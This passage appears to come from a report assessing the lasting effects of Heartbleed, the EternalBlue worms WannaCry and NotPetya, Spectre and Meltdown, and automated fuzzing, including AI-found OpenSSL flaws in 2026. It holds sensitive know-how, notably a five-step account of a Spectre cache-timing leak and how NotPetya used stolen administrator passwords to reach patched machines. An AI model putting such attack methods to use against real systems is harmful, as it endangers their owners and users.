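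By the same argument, a low count after 2016 did not show that the repair had made OpenSSL secure, any more than a low count before 2014 had shown it was secure. Testing its security required someone to search the code much harder.

### What AI found in 2026

On January 27, 2026, OpenSSL published 12 vulnerabilities. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits all 12 to researchers from the security company AISLE, one of them jointly with someone outside the company. AISLE (2026) says that its AI system discovered all 12 and that its staff then confirmed them. The OpenSSL Foundation's technology chief confirmed that AISLE had reported all 12 and praised the reports' quality.

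OpenSSL rated ten of the twelve flaws low severity, one moderate and one high. The high-rated flaw could crash a program that opens a specially made encrypted message, and might let an attacker run code on the machine. People quickly developed exploits for it and put them online, according to an AISLE account quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026).

Three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and one of those came from the program OpenSSL was built on. All three had survived the post-Heartbleed cleanup, at least two outside audits and years of fuzzing. This supports Walden's warning about counts.

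The ages of the other flaws reflect less well on the project. According to OpenSSL's lists of affected versions, five of the 12 affect only version 3.0 or later, so developers introduced them after the previous release in 2018. That was years after Heartbleed, when the new reviews and tests were already in use. These five include both of the flaws rated above low severity.

OpenSSL fixed seven more flaws in April. AISLE (2026) counts five as its own finds, with others from Anthropic and the Chinese company Tencent. It says several other teams independently reported two of those five. As with Heartbleed, separate teams found the same flaws at about the same time, so attackers with similar tools could presumably have found them too. SecurityWeek (2026) noted that a later release fixed half a dozen flaws credited to an Anthropic employee. The most recent release, on December 1, fixed 16 flaws,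 according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

*OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*, a yearly tally on the vulnerability-tracking site stack.watch, extends Walden's series. Its method may differ slightly from his, and its 2026 figure may not include the latest fixes.

| Period | Published vulnerabilities per year | Source |
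|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 4.0 | Walden |
| Last four years before Heartbleed | 7.0 | Walden |
| 2014–2016 | 30.3 | Walden |
| 2017–2019 | 7.3 | Walden |
| 2020–2022 | 8.7 | stack.watch |
| 2023–2025 | 18.0 | stack.watch |
| 2026 so far | At least 68 | stack.watch |

The 2026 figure is more than double the yearly average after Heartbleed. If Walden is right, much of the increase comes from people and machines searching harder. The severity ratings support this explanation. All eight flaws dated November 10 and 17 in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* have the lowest rating, although SecurityWeek counts at least two high-severity flaws in 2026, against one in 2025. It is too early to tell whether this wave will fade within three years, as the last one did. The last search relied on a limited supply of skilled people, whereas AI may keep the cost of searching low permanently.

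### Grading Heartbleed

Breach rates get the grade *cannot be measured*. The attack left no trace in a server's logs, and a thief who read a password out of memory could use it weeks later, when the break-in would look like any other case of stolen credentials. The saved traffic came from too few networks to make up for the missing log evidence. Any rise in breaches was probably brief, because the share of popular HTTPS sites that were vulnerable fell from at least 24% to about 3% in two months. But this inference from patching doesn't show how large the rise was.

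Spending gets a grade of *lasting* and *local*, with low confidence. OpenSSL went from receiving about $2,000 a year in donations to having four funded developers, and by 2026 it had a foundation with its own technology chief and community manager. No continuous budget record is available, so the grade is based on the project's staffing. Other costs were temporary. Cloudflare, which runs websites' traffic through its own network, estimated that revoking its customers' certificates would cost about $400,000 a month in extra bandwidth. It is unknown whether organizations in general spent more on security because of Heartbleed.

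Practice also scores as *lasting* and *local*, with high confidence for OpenSSL. The reviews, automated tests and larger pool of contributors were still in place more than five years later.

There is much less sign of change elsewhere. Heartbleed gave website operators a strong reason to adopt forward secrecy, a way of encrypting traffic that prevents someone who steals a site's key from using it to read traffic recorded earlier. Durumeric and colleagues found that adoption had been rising slowly before April 2014 and then stalled until at least August. Funders started supporting other open-source projects, but the Log4Shell flaw of 2021 was in another widely used library maintained by volunteers. The rush to patch in April 2014 doesn't seem to have become a habit either. In Verizon's figures for 2025, the median time to fully fix a known exploited vulnerability was 43 days.

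## Scoring EternalBlue: WannaCry, NotPetya and after

An attacker using Heartbleed had to query one server at a time and hope the reply held something useful. EternalBlue let an attacker run any program on a vulnerable Windows computer, including one that used EternalBlue to attack the next computer. In 2017, attackers twice built it into a worm, which is software that copies itself between machines without human help.

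EternalBlue exploited a flaw in version 1 of Server Message Block (SMBv1), an old protocol for sharing files and printers on a network. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) found the flaw and kept the exploit to itself for five years. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, reportedly after a tip-off. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online. WannaCry started spreading on May 12 and NotPetya on June 27.

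EternalBlue had been a zero-day for the NSA, but it was an n-day for everyone who picked it up from the leak, at least on the versions of Windows that Microsoft still supported. WannaCry came 59 days after the patch, as WeLiveSecurity (2020), the news site of the antivirus firm ESET, points out, and NotPetya came 105 days after it. Users of the older Windows XP had a better excuse for being unpatched, since Microsoft gave them a patch only after WannaCry had started spreading.

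### How one machine can sink a network

Unlike an ordinary break-in, a worm doesn't require someone to spend time on each victim, because every machine it infects starts looking for more. The outbreak grows until it runs out of vulnerable machines or somebody stops it. WannaCry infected up to 10,000 computers an hour, locking their files and demanding a ransom. It first tried to contact a particular web domain, and on the first evening a security researcher found that making the domain answer kept the files from being locked. By then WannaCry had affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

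WannaCry could enter only machines that lacked the patch. NotPetya also carried Mimikatz, a tool that reads passwords out of a computer's memory, so it could steal an administrator's password from an unpatched machine and use it to log in to patched ones. Suppose a company has patched 980 of the 1,000 computers on its network. WannaCry can infect at most 20 of them, but NotPetya can infect all 1,000 if one of the unpatched machines holds an administrator password that works on every machine. A high patching rate is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a worm like NotPetya will do.

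NotPetya could get into a company without EternalBlue. Its makers, whom the US and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in updates to M.E.Doc, a tax program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used. Steinberg and colleagues think NotPetya was so dangerous because it could reach patched machines. Nobody seems to have divided the damage between EternalBlue and Mimikatz, so NotPetya's total losses are an upper limit on EternalBlue's share.

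NotPetya infected the entire global network of the Danish shipping company Maersk through a computer in Odessa that had M.E.Doc installed, as the journalist Andy Greenberg told the podcast Darknet Diaries. Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and 17 of its 76 ports came to a halt. NotPetya also wiped almost all of the roughly 150 servers that controlled who could log in to what. These servers backed each other up, and nobody had planned for losing them all at once. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

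Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign of the network's security, but it never happened because it didn't count towards IT executives' pay. The advertising group WPP, whose systems were less integrated, lost about $15 million, compared with roughly $300 million at Maersk. The two businesses are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap is consistent with less integration limiting the damage.

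### The National Health Service

The best evidence on WannaCry comes from England's National Health Service (NHS). *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the organizations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 had no reported infection, but many had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, or relied on data from a trust that had done so. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

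NHS England, which ran the emergency response, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments. It estimated the widely quoted figure of 19,000 by assuming the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments.

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. The NHS's old computers are often blamed, but Windows XP ran on about 5% of its equipment, including some MRI scanners that hospitals couldn't update themselves. NHS Digital, the service's technology arm, had told trusts on March 17 and again on April 28 to install the Windows 7 patch, but it had no formal way of checking whether they did. None of the 88 trusts whose security it had inspected before the attack had passed. Patching sped up once the worm was out, and 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches by the evening of May 14, two days into the outbreak.

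*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) measured the disruption using hospital records from April to June 2017. The difference-in-differences method compares the change at infected trusts with the change at other trusts over the same days, which removes the effect of anything that affected all hospitals equally. In the week of the attack, infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, with emergency admissions down 4% and planned admissions down 9%. Infected trusts also cancelled about 13,500 extra outpatient appointments. Total activity across all trusts was no different from a normal week.

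Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost activity at £5.9 million, with a margin of error from £3.6 million to £8.2 million. The comparison with uninfected hospitals is biased in both directions, because some of them took in diverted patients, which widens the gap, and some had shut down their own systems, which narrows it. Deaths in emergency departments didn't rise, but the researchers call mortality a crude measure of harm. It wouldn't capture, for example, the effect on the at least 139 patients whose urgent referrals for suspected cancer were cancelled.

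The UK health department estimated much higher costs: £19 million in lost output, £0.5 million for extra IT support during the attack and £73 million for recovering data and systems afterwards. The lost-output figure assumes that WannaCry disrupted 1% of all NHS services, including family doctors, whereas Ghafur and colleagues used observed changes in hospitals only. If the department is roughly right, recovery cost almost four times as much as the lost output.

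### Losses at the victims' customers

NotPetya's victims included large listed companies, which have to publish material losses. In the Federal Reserve study *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) used company filings and news reports to identify eight such firms, with combined losses of $1.8 billion. They then used a database of supply relationships to find 233 of the firms' customers. They compared each customer's profits before and after the attack with those of similar-sized companies in the same industry and country that did not buy from the eight.

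The customers' annual operating profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison group, a large drop given that the typical company in the sample earned about 5%. The customers lost $7.3 billion in total, four times the direct losses, by an estimate the study calls conservative. Customers with five or more suppliers in the relevant industry had no detectable losses. The study also detected none among the eight firms' own suppliers or the affected customers' own customers.

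The "four times" figure is uncertain, because the 1.3 has a standard error of 0.6 and the data fit anything from about 0.1 to 2.5. Some of the lost business may also have gone to rivals in the comparison group, which would make the gap larger than the true loss. The pattern is still plausible, because the customers who suffered were those who couldn't easily switch suppliers. A count of infected companies can therefore leave out most of the cost of an outbreak.

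### Where the $10 billion comes from

Almost every account of NotPetya says that it cost $10 billion. Steinberg and colleagues attribute this figure to a White House assessment, which Greenberg had reported in 2018 with confirmation from a former presidential adviser. Bateman (2020), in *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance*, attributes it to the insurance industry's leading loss-estimation service and adds that insurance covered about $3 billion of the total. It isn't clear how the White House or the loss-estimation service calculated the figure, or whether they did so independently.

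Known losses add up to less. By the end of 2017, companies had reported $1.2 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Some of those early figures were too low. The insurance data company Verisk later put FedEx's loss at about $1 billion, up from the $300 million FedEx first disclosed. The drugmaker Merck reported a loss of $870 million in filings cited by Treasury & Risk (2019), but claimed at least $1.3 billion from its insurers.

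In a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, could trace $4.9 billion in losses from NotPetya. He assumes that victims who published no figure lost little, which is fair for listed companies but less so for private ones, since they can keep their losses quiet. His total also includes up to $560 million for Ukraine. His *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* explains that this number comes from a Ukrainian minister's "boldest assumption" of 0.5% of GDP, with no known method behind it.

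| Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | Losses that companies had reported by the end of 2017 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| $1.8 billion | Direct losses at eight listed companies | Crosignani and colleagues |
| $4.9 billion | Losses traceable to known victims, including Ukraine | Irregular Warfare Initiative |
| $7.3 billion | Lost profits at customers of the eight companies | Crosignani and colleagues |
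| $10 billion | Total damage, method unclear | Steinberg and colleagues; Bateman |

The two figures from Crosignani and colleagues add up to $9.1 billion, but this doesn't confirm the $10 billion figure, because their study leaves out Ukraine, Russia and all unlisted companies, and the $10 billion may not include customers' losses. The $10 billion figure is usable as an order of magnitude, and about half of it has some documentation.

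### What was still exposed years later

A Windows machine can expose SMBv1 to the internet without being vulnerable to EternalBlue, because the patch fixes the flaw without removing the protocol. About a million machines exposed SMBv1 in May 2020, according to Shodan data cited by WeLiveSecurity, but many of them may have been patched. Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, used Shodan to count machines that seemed to be actually vulnerable and found 5,565 in July 2022, some of which were decoys. Because the two counts measure different things, they can't show how far the number of vulnerable machines fell between those dates, although Kopriva does say that it had dropped a good deal and was still slowly declining.

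Shodan also can't scan inside private networks, where a worm does most of its damage. The journal article *Ransomware* reports that about 2,300 NHS computers still ran Windows XP in 2019, two years after WannaCry. Any of those without the emergency patch would have been open to the same attack from another machine on the same network, even if no internet scan could find them.

Antivirus companies' reports give the impression that the WannaCry outbreak never ended. WannaCry made up 40.5% of ESET's ransomware detections in the first quarter of 2020. In 2021 it was the only ransomware among the ten types of malware that Trend Micro detected most often.

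But a detection only means that a security product recognized something, and usually blocked it. A single forgotten infected machine can set off alarms on other computers for years. An analyst quoted in IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* thought most WannaCry infections in 2022 came from automated campaigns that nobody had switched off. Trend Micro likewise noted that the people behind WannaCry weren't actively launching attacks. Criminals had also released versions without the kill switch that stopped the original, so some of the activity came from new attacks, but how much is unknown.

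Detections of EternalBlue are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because antivirus products can't distinguish them from companies' own security tests. Detections peaked in the second quarter of 2019, two years after the leak, and ESET told Verdict that part of the rise came from security teams using the exploit to look for weak spots in their own networks. Criminals were using it too, for instance to install software that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers. By the end of March 2020 the number of attempts had halved but was still in the hundreds of thousands a day.

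### Nine years without another one

After two global worms in seven weeks, more seemed likely. According to Bateman, insurance modelers studied a hypothetical successor that might cost up to $193 billion, about twenty times as much as NotPetya. No attack since has caused losses close to that, and Johansmeyer's 2026 article still ranks NotPetya as the most significant cyber event since 2008. Even the 2017 losses look modest in a 25-year tally published by The Loop, a political science blog. It places about 93% of the losses from major cyber catastrophes before 2008, largely because of the worms of 2003 and 2004.

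This is probably partly because criminals have little use for a global worm. It hits victims everywhere at once, including those who can't pay, and draws the attention of governments worldwide. Ransomware gangs do better by choosing their victims. IT Pro reports that later groups such as Conti and LockBit automated parts of their attacks, but that worm-like spreading had largely fallen out of use.

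For governments, the drawback is a lack of control. NotPetya infected companies in Russia, including the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank. Johansmeyer doubts that this risk would make a state hesitate. He estimates the damage to Russia at perhaps $245 million, from a chain of guesses that he admits is rough, and argues that a loss of this size wouldn't change Moscow's decisions.

Suitable exploits are also rare. A worm of this type needs a flaw that can be exploited over the network, without a password or a click, in software that runs on a huge number of machines. BlueKeep, a Windows flaw from 2019, met these conditions but didn't lead to a global outbreak.

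It is hard to say which of these reasons matters most, and nine years without such an outbreak is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one were 10% every year, there would still be a 39% chance of seeing none in nine years.

### The changes that followed

Several organizations spent more on security after 2017. Maersk approved nearly every security measure its IT staff asked for and was hiring 26 people a week. Ghafur and colleagues describe a considerable increase in capital investment in NHS cybersecurity, including money for moving to Windows 10. But not all of the early NHS money was new. The National Audit Office lists £21 million for major trauma centers, which came out of existing IT budgets, and £50 million for central support, which dates to 2015.

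In autumn 2017, Microsoft stopped including the SMBv1 server, which EternalBlue attacked, in new installations of Windows 10. This probably did more than any warning to reduce the number of exposed machines, because it required nothing from users. But Microsoft had already declared the protocol obsolete in 2013, so WannaCry at most sped up its removal.

The leak also embarrassed the US government. In November 2017 the White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for their own use. The process was several years old, but the public had seen only a redacted version of the rules. Outsiders still can't tell how many flaws the agencies keep, so it is unclear whether publication changed their decisions. The 59 days between the SMBv1 patch and WannaCry were clearly not enough time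 to protect most machines. Disclosing the flaw five years earlier would probably have left far fewer open to attack, because more of them would have been updated or replaced.

Insurance changed more visibly. Merck and the food company Mondelez claimed for NotPetya under general property policies, which didn't mention cyberattacks. Some of their insurers refused to pay, citing war exclusions, which deny cover for "hostile or warlike action" by a state or its agents. Such clauses go back to the 1700s, but Bateman says nobody had applied one to a cyber incident before. The insurers had some official support, because the US and UK had publicly blamed Russia for the attack in February 2018 (Meyer 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*).

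The insurers did not win with this argument in court. Mondelez settled in 2022. New Jersey courts ruled in favor of Merck, which settled with its remaining insurers in early 2024. By then insurers were rewriting their contracts. Since March 2023 Lloyd's of London, the largest specialist insurance market, has required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks. Bateman had advised against making cover depend on who was behind an attack, since that is slow and expensive to prove. He preferred one exclusion for catastrophic losses from any cause and a narrower one for areas with actual fighting.

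### Grading EternalBlue

Breach rates score as *transient* and *ecosystem-wide*, with moderate confidence. Companies notice at once when an outbreak disables their computers, unlike thefts through Heartbleed, which victims often couldn't detect, so the record shows both outbreaks and the absence of a third. Activity at the infected English hospitals had mostly recovered within a week. The score is less certain for the quieter use of EternalBlue in ordinary break-ins. Detections measure that use badly, but they too had fallen to half their peak within three years of the leak. Verizon's narrow definition of a breach would exclude much of this case, since NHS Digital believes that WannaCry stole no patient data.

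The score for spending is *cannot be measured*. Spending clearly rose at Maersk and probably in the NHS, but the available figures stop too soon to show whether either was still spending above its earlier trend in 2022.

The grade for practice is *lasting* and *local*. SMBv1 is still absent from new Windows installations, but Microsoft might have removed it by now even without WannaCry, so confidence that EternalBlue caused the change is low. The new insurance terms apply to organizations in general and would be graded *ecosystem-wide* if insurers counted as defenders. The grade excludes them because they determine who pays for an attack and do little to change how anyone prevents one.

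## Scoring Spectre and Meltdown: an expensive repair with few known attacks

Patches for Heartbleed and EternalBlue corrected mistakes in software. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers made public in January 2018, came from a design feature that makes processors fast, so repairing them made processors slower.

Suppose a barista sees a regular customer at the door and starts making the usual, a coffee with oat milk. This usually saves time, but today the customer wants tea. The barista pours the coffee away but leaves the oat milk on the counter. The next customer orders oat milk, gets it unusually fast, and can guess what the regular normally drinks.

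Something similar happens in a processor when the next step of a program depends on a value that is still on its way from memory. The wait can take several hundred clock cycles, so the processor predicts the outcome from earlier ones and carries on, which engineers call speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched along the way stays in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can find out what is there by timing how long reads take. Engineers had assumed that the discarded work was harmless.

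### How the leak works

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how to use this to steal data. Suppose a program holds a list of 16 items and checks that any position a user requests is within the list.

1. The attacker asks for valid positions many times, which trains the processor to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker clears the cache and asks for a position far outside the list, where the program keeps a secret. Say the secret is the letter T, which computers store as the number 84.
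3. While the check waits for memory, the processor runs ahead, reads the secret and uses it to pick one of 256 places in a second list. It fetches place 84.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its work, but place 84 is still in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of all 256 places. Place 84 is the fastest, so the secret is 84.

Spectre needs a suitable snippet of code in the victim's program, but such snippets are common. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the browser's own memory. They confirmed the flaw on chips from Intel and AMD and on Arm-based phone chips.

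Meltdown crosses a different boundary, the one between ordinary programs and the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and can access everything on the machine, and ordinary programs aren't allowed to read its memory. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues found in *Meltdown* (2018) that on Intel chips, instructions running ahead could use forbidden data before the processor blocked access to it. This let any program read the kernel's memory at up to 503 kilobytes a second, without needing a snippet in anyone else's code.

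That made Meltdown easier to exploit than Spectre, but also easier to fix. Operating systems had kept the kernel's memory mapped into every program's address space to save time. A defense called KAISER removes it from there, which leaves Meltdown almost nothing to read. KAISER's designers had built it to stop a different attack, as *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) points out. Windows, Linux and Apple's OS X all had versions of it ready when Meltdown became public.

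No single patch could do the same for Spectre, because the victim's program leaks data that it is allowed to read. Software makers could block speculation after every check, but Kocher and colleagues warned that this would slow programs severely. Most fixes therefore target particular patterns of dangerous code, according to *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021). Kocher and colleagues regarded any fix short of new processor designs as a stop-gap.

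### The search for real attacks

Within a month, the testing organization AV-Test had collected almost 140 files related to the two flaws. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, looked some of them up and found undisguised names such as "MeltdownTest.exe", which suggested that they were researchers' test code. He doubted that malware would ever use the flaws much, because reading memory doesn't let an attacker run programs on the target. He compared the flaws to Heartbleed, which he thought attackers had hardly exploited.

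A more worrying file turned up in 2021, when Julien Voisin, a French researcher, found a working Spectre exploit on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site. The exploit could read the file where Linux stores users' scrambled passwords. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* traced it to CANVAS, a commercial tool for testing a company's defenses, whose maker had advertised the exploit since February 2018. Cracked copies of CANVAS had been circulating on Telegram since at least October 2020, so criminals could get the exploit without writing it. There was no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

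As of late 2026, no criminal or state campaign is publicly known to have used Spectre or Meltdown. Cloudflare is one of the better places to look for such attacks because it runs customers' code on its servers. It puts tens of thousands of customers in one process so that programs start quickly, and until recently no hardware boundary separated them. Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that the company found no signs of exploitation in three years.

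### What the silence is worth

The same two engineers also give a reason to discount that finding. Cloudflare had a detector that watched for processor activity typical of Spectre and moved each suspicious program into its own process. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) attacked the live service, using only programs they controlled, and stole a login token at up to 12 bits a second, compared with 120 bits an hour in an earlier demonstration. At the new top speed, stealing a 64-character password would take about 43 seconds instead of more than four hours.

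The detector missed the attack because it isolated a program only after a run had finished, and the researchers kept a single run going for hours. Their network traffic also diluted the pattern the detector was built to detect. Cloudflare has since improved the detector and added hardware barriers between customers, but a criminal using the same method could have gone unnoticed during much of the three years.

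Most organizations have no such detector at all. Spectre reads memory without changing it, so a victim may have nothing to find afterwards. How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed an attack. Take a forecaster who starts out thinking it equally likely that a campaign happened and that it didn't. A mass criminal campaign would put the exploit on thousands of machines, where antivirus companies collect samples, so suppose the chance of noticing it is 95%. Hearing nothing then cuts the probability of such a campaign from 50% to about 5%:

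0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.05

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a spy agency has stolen one encryption key from one server, and a 10% chance that anyone would notice such a theft. Hearing nothing lowers the probability of a theft only to 47%. These numbers are invented, but the scarcity of known attacks is still much better evidence against mass use than against espionage.

### The successors

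Researchers have kept finding ways around the repairs. In 2018 Intel introduced eIBRS, a hardware defense meant to stop ordinary programs from influencing the predictions the processor makes for the kernel. *Inspecting the Residual Attack Surface of Cross-privilege Spectre v2*, from the Amsterdam research group VUSec, bypassed all of Intel's deployed protections and read Linux kernel memory at 3.5 kilobytes a second. *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, 2025) later described a timing error that undermines eIBRS. VUSec's *Training Solo* read kernel memory at 17 kilobytes a second on recent Intel chips. It got the kernel's own code to train the false predictions, so separating the kernel's predictions from those of other programs didn't help.

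New flaws were still emerging in the summer of 2026. In August, two researchers at MIT exploited a gap of a few nanoseconds in Intel's and AMD's protections and read the Linux password file in 18 minutes. According to *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026), AMD issued a fix, while Intel chose to pay the pair a bounty instead. Chips based on RISC-V, a newer family of designs, turned out to be vulnerable to all the major variants of Spectre, and defenses written for other chips don't carry over directly (SC Media, *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips*, 2026).

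VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), published in September, describes an attack on the compilers that browsers and the Linux kernel use to turn code into machine instructions as it runs. When such a compiler replaces old code with new code in the same place, the processor may still hold predictions that point to where the old code was. The attack affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors (Kovacs, 2026) and can leak the hash of the Linux root password in minutes (Underhill, 2026). A hash is a scrambled password, so an attacker would still have to crack it.

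Many of these demonstrations assume that the attacker can already run code on the victim's machine. On a home computer, that usually means the machine is already compromised. Kaspersky similarly criticizes earlier research on cloud servers, because some of it assumed that the attacker had installed malware on the host. It credits researchers at ETH Zurich with dropping that assumption in VMScape, an attack launched from inside a rented virtual machine.

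Renting a cloud machine is legal and cheap, so the cloud is the most realistic setting for these attacks. VUSec's Rain project showed that a Google Cloud customer could find out who else was on the same hardware and extract a web server's encryption key within hours. The attack combined two flaws dating from 2018. The cloud's protections had blocked the known attacks without removing the causes. VUSec concedes that after eight years, security experts still question how serious such flaws are in practice.

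### What the defenses cost

Defenses like KAISER slow a program down each time it calls the kernel, because the processor has to switch to a different map of memory. The slowdown therefore depends on how often the program makes those calls. When the Linux company Red Hat tested the first patches in January 2018, databases handling many small transactions slowed by 8% to 19%, while scientific programs, which mostly calculate, slowed by 2% to 5%. A company whose database servers do 19% less work needs about 23% more servers to handle the same load.

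Browser makers gave up on protecting websites from each other inside a single process and moved them into separate processes, which use more memory. In 2018, Google put the increase at about 10% to 13% for Chrome's version, Site Isolation. Browsers also made their clocks less precise because Spectre depends on timing, but Schwarzl and colleagues showed that an attacker can amplify the timing difference until a coarse clock can measure it.

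Other defenses broke working software. Linux can load small add-ons, called BPF programs, into its kernel. *Mitigating Spectre-PHT using Speculation Barriers in Linux BPF* (2024) examined 844 real programs and found that the checks against Spectre affected 24% to 54% of them. Users who needed a program that the checks rejected had to turn the defenses off.

Some makers have since removed protections themselves. In 2025 Intel and Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, agreed to drop them from the software that runs calculations on Intel's graphics chips, making it up to 20% faster. They reasoned that the kernel already had its own protections, so this extra layer added too little security to justify the slowdown. Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* notes that Intel's own packages already left the layer out. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable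 Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* reports that the kernel's protections stayed on. Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, agreed with the decision because the attacks are hard to get working and there are "way easier ways to attack systems".

### Strong defense or weak demand

The lack of known attacks could mean either that the repairs prevented them and the money was well spent, or that attackers had easier methods and would have ignored the flaws anyway.

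The repairs deserve the most credit for the lack of known attacks in browsers. A web page that could steal passwords from other open pages would have been valuable to criminals, because they wouldn't have needed to break into the victim's computer first. Browser makers responded quickly, and browsers usually update themselves, so attackers never had a large group of unprotected users to exploit.

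Elsewhere, the second reading fits better. Attackers started on Heartbleed within a day and were still using EternalBlue years after its patch. Some machines also remained unprotected against Spectre, including those whose owners had turned the defenses off, and by 2020 at the latest criminals could get a ready-made exploit, but nobody is known to have used it. The contrast with Heartbleed also suggests Grooten's explanation is incomplete. Heartbleed, too, only let attackers read memory, but they could use it from anywhere on the internet, whereas Spectre generally requires running code on the victim's processor. An intruder who can do that usually has simpler options, such as Mimikatz, the tool NotPetya used to collect passwords.

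The two explanations overlap, because a defense that slows an attack also makes the alternatives more attractive. Decoys could help to tell them apart. Researchers could rent pairs of cloud servers, switch off the protections on one server in each pair, and keep a different password in the memory of each server and nowhere else. If stolen passwords came mainly from the unprotected servers, that would suggest the protections were preventing thefts. If none appeared from either group over several years, that would suggest weak demand for the attack, at least among attackers who choose targets widely. A spy agency would probably never touch the decoys, so the best evidence about agencies would be another leak like the Shadow Brokers', showing whether an agency's toolkit contained a Spectre exploit and how often the agency used it.

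Until such evidence exists, weak demand seems the better explanation for ordinary computers, and the question is open for browsers and the cloud. Demand could rise, because the attacks have become faster and more practical since 2018.

### Grading Spectre and Meltdown

The grade for breach rates is *cannot be measured*. There are no known victims, but targeted theft could easily have gone unrecorded. Mass use would probably have shown up, so any effect on the overall breach rate was very likely small.

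Spending is also scored *cannot be measured*. The slowdowns added to server and electricity costs, but no consistent record separates those costs from ordinary growth in computing. A one-time slowdown is weak evidence about security budgets, which may not have changed.

Practice scores as *lasting*, with high confidence, and *ecosystem-wide*, with less confidence. Separate processes for websites, separate memory for the kernel and hardware limits on prediction were still in use more than five years later, and Cloudflare added its hardware barriers as recently as September 2025. Because KAISER originated earlier, part of this might have happened anyway, though probably not on every major operating system at once. The changes spread beyond processors to the browsers, operating systems and cloud services that almost every organization uses. The *ecosystem-wide* label is still less certain because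 a few dozen makers did the work and most of their customers only had to install updates.

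## Scoring automated fuzzing: a method both sides could use

Researchers found Spectre and Meltdown by studying how processors work. Many flaws in ordinary software take less insight to find, because fuzzing tools can expose them by trying odd inputs until the program breaks. Attackers and software makers can run the same tools, so the effect on security depends on who uses them first and who uses them more.

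### How a fuzzer works

Take a program that opens image files. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the usual procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. A developer supplies a few sample files.
2. The fuzzer picks one and changes it at random, for instance by flipping a bit.
3. It runs the program on the changed file and records which parts of the code ran.
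4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file so that a developer can reproduce the crash.
5. If the program doesn't crash but the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the samples. Then it returns to step 2.

Step 5 greatly reduces the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing all four at random would take about 4.3 billion tries on average. A fuzzer that keeps every partial success needs about 256 tries per byte, or about 1,000 in all, provided it changes the right byte each time.

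Some dangerous errors don't cause a crash. A server attacked through Heartbleed, now a standard demonstration bug for fuzzers, kept running normally while it leaked memory. Developers therefore usually add sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program when it does something like reading memory it shouldn't.

### From line noise to a free service

In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was logged in over a phone line during a storm. Noise on the line garbled what he typed, and programs crashed when they should have rejected the input. Miller, Fredriksen and So then fed random characters to almost 90 utilities on each of six versions of UNIX and crashed 24% to 33% of them. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities* (1989) reported these results, and the journal version, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*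 (1990), reported nearly the same range.

Miller, Koski and colleagues retested the systems in 1995 and found them noticeably more reliable but still prone to crashing. In 2018, Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* used Miller's original tools and still found bugs in a then-current version of Ubuntu Linux.

Microsoft's SAGE, from the late 2000s, recorded which conditions in the code an input had met, then calculated an input that would meet different ones. This gets past a check on four bytes at once, where a partly correct guess gets no further than a wrong one. SAGE found about a third of the bugs that fuzzing turned up in Windows 7's file-handling code, although it usually ran after the other tools. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) cites Microsoft's conclusion that this saved the company millions of dollars in later patches.

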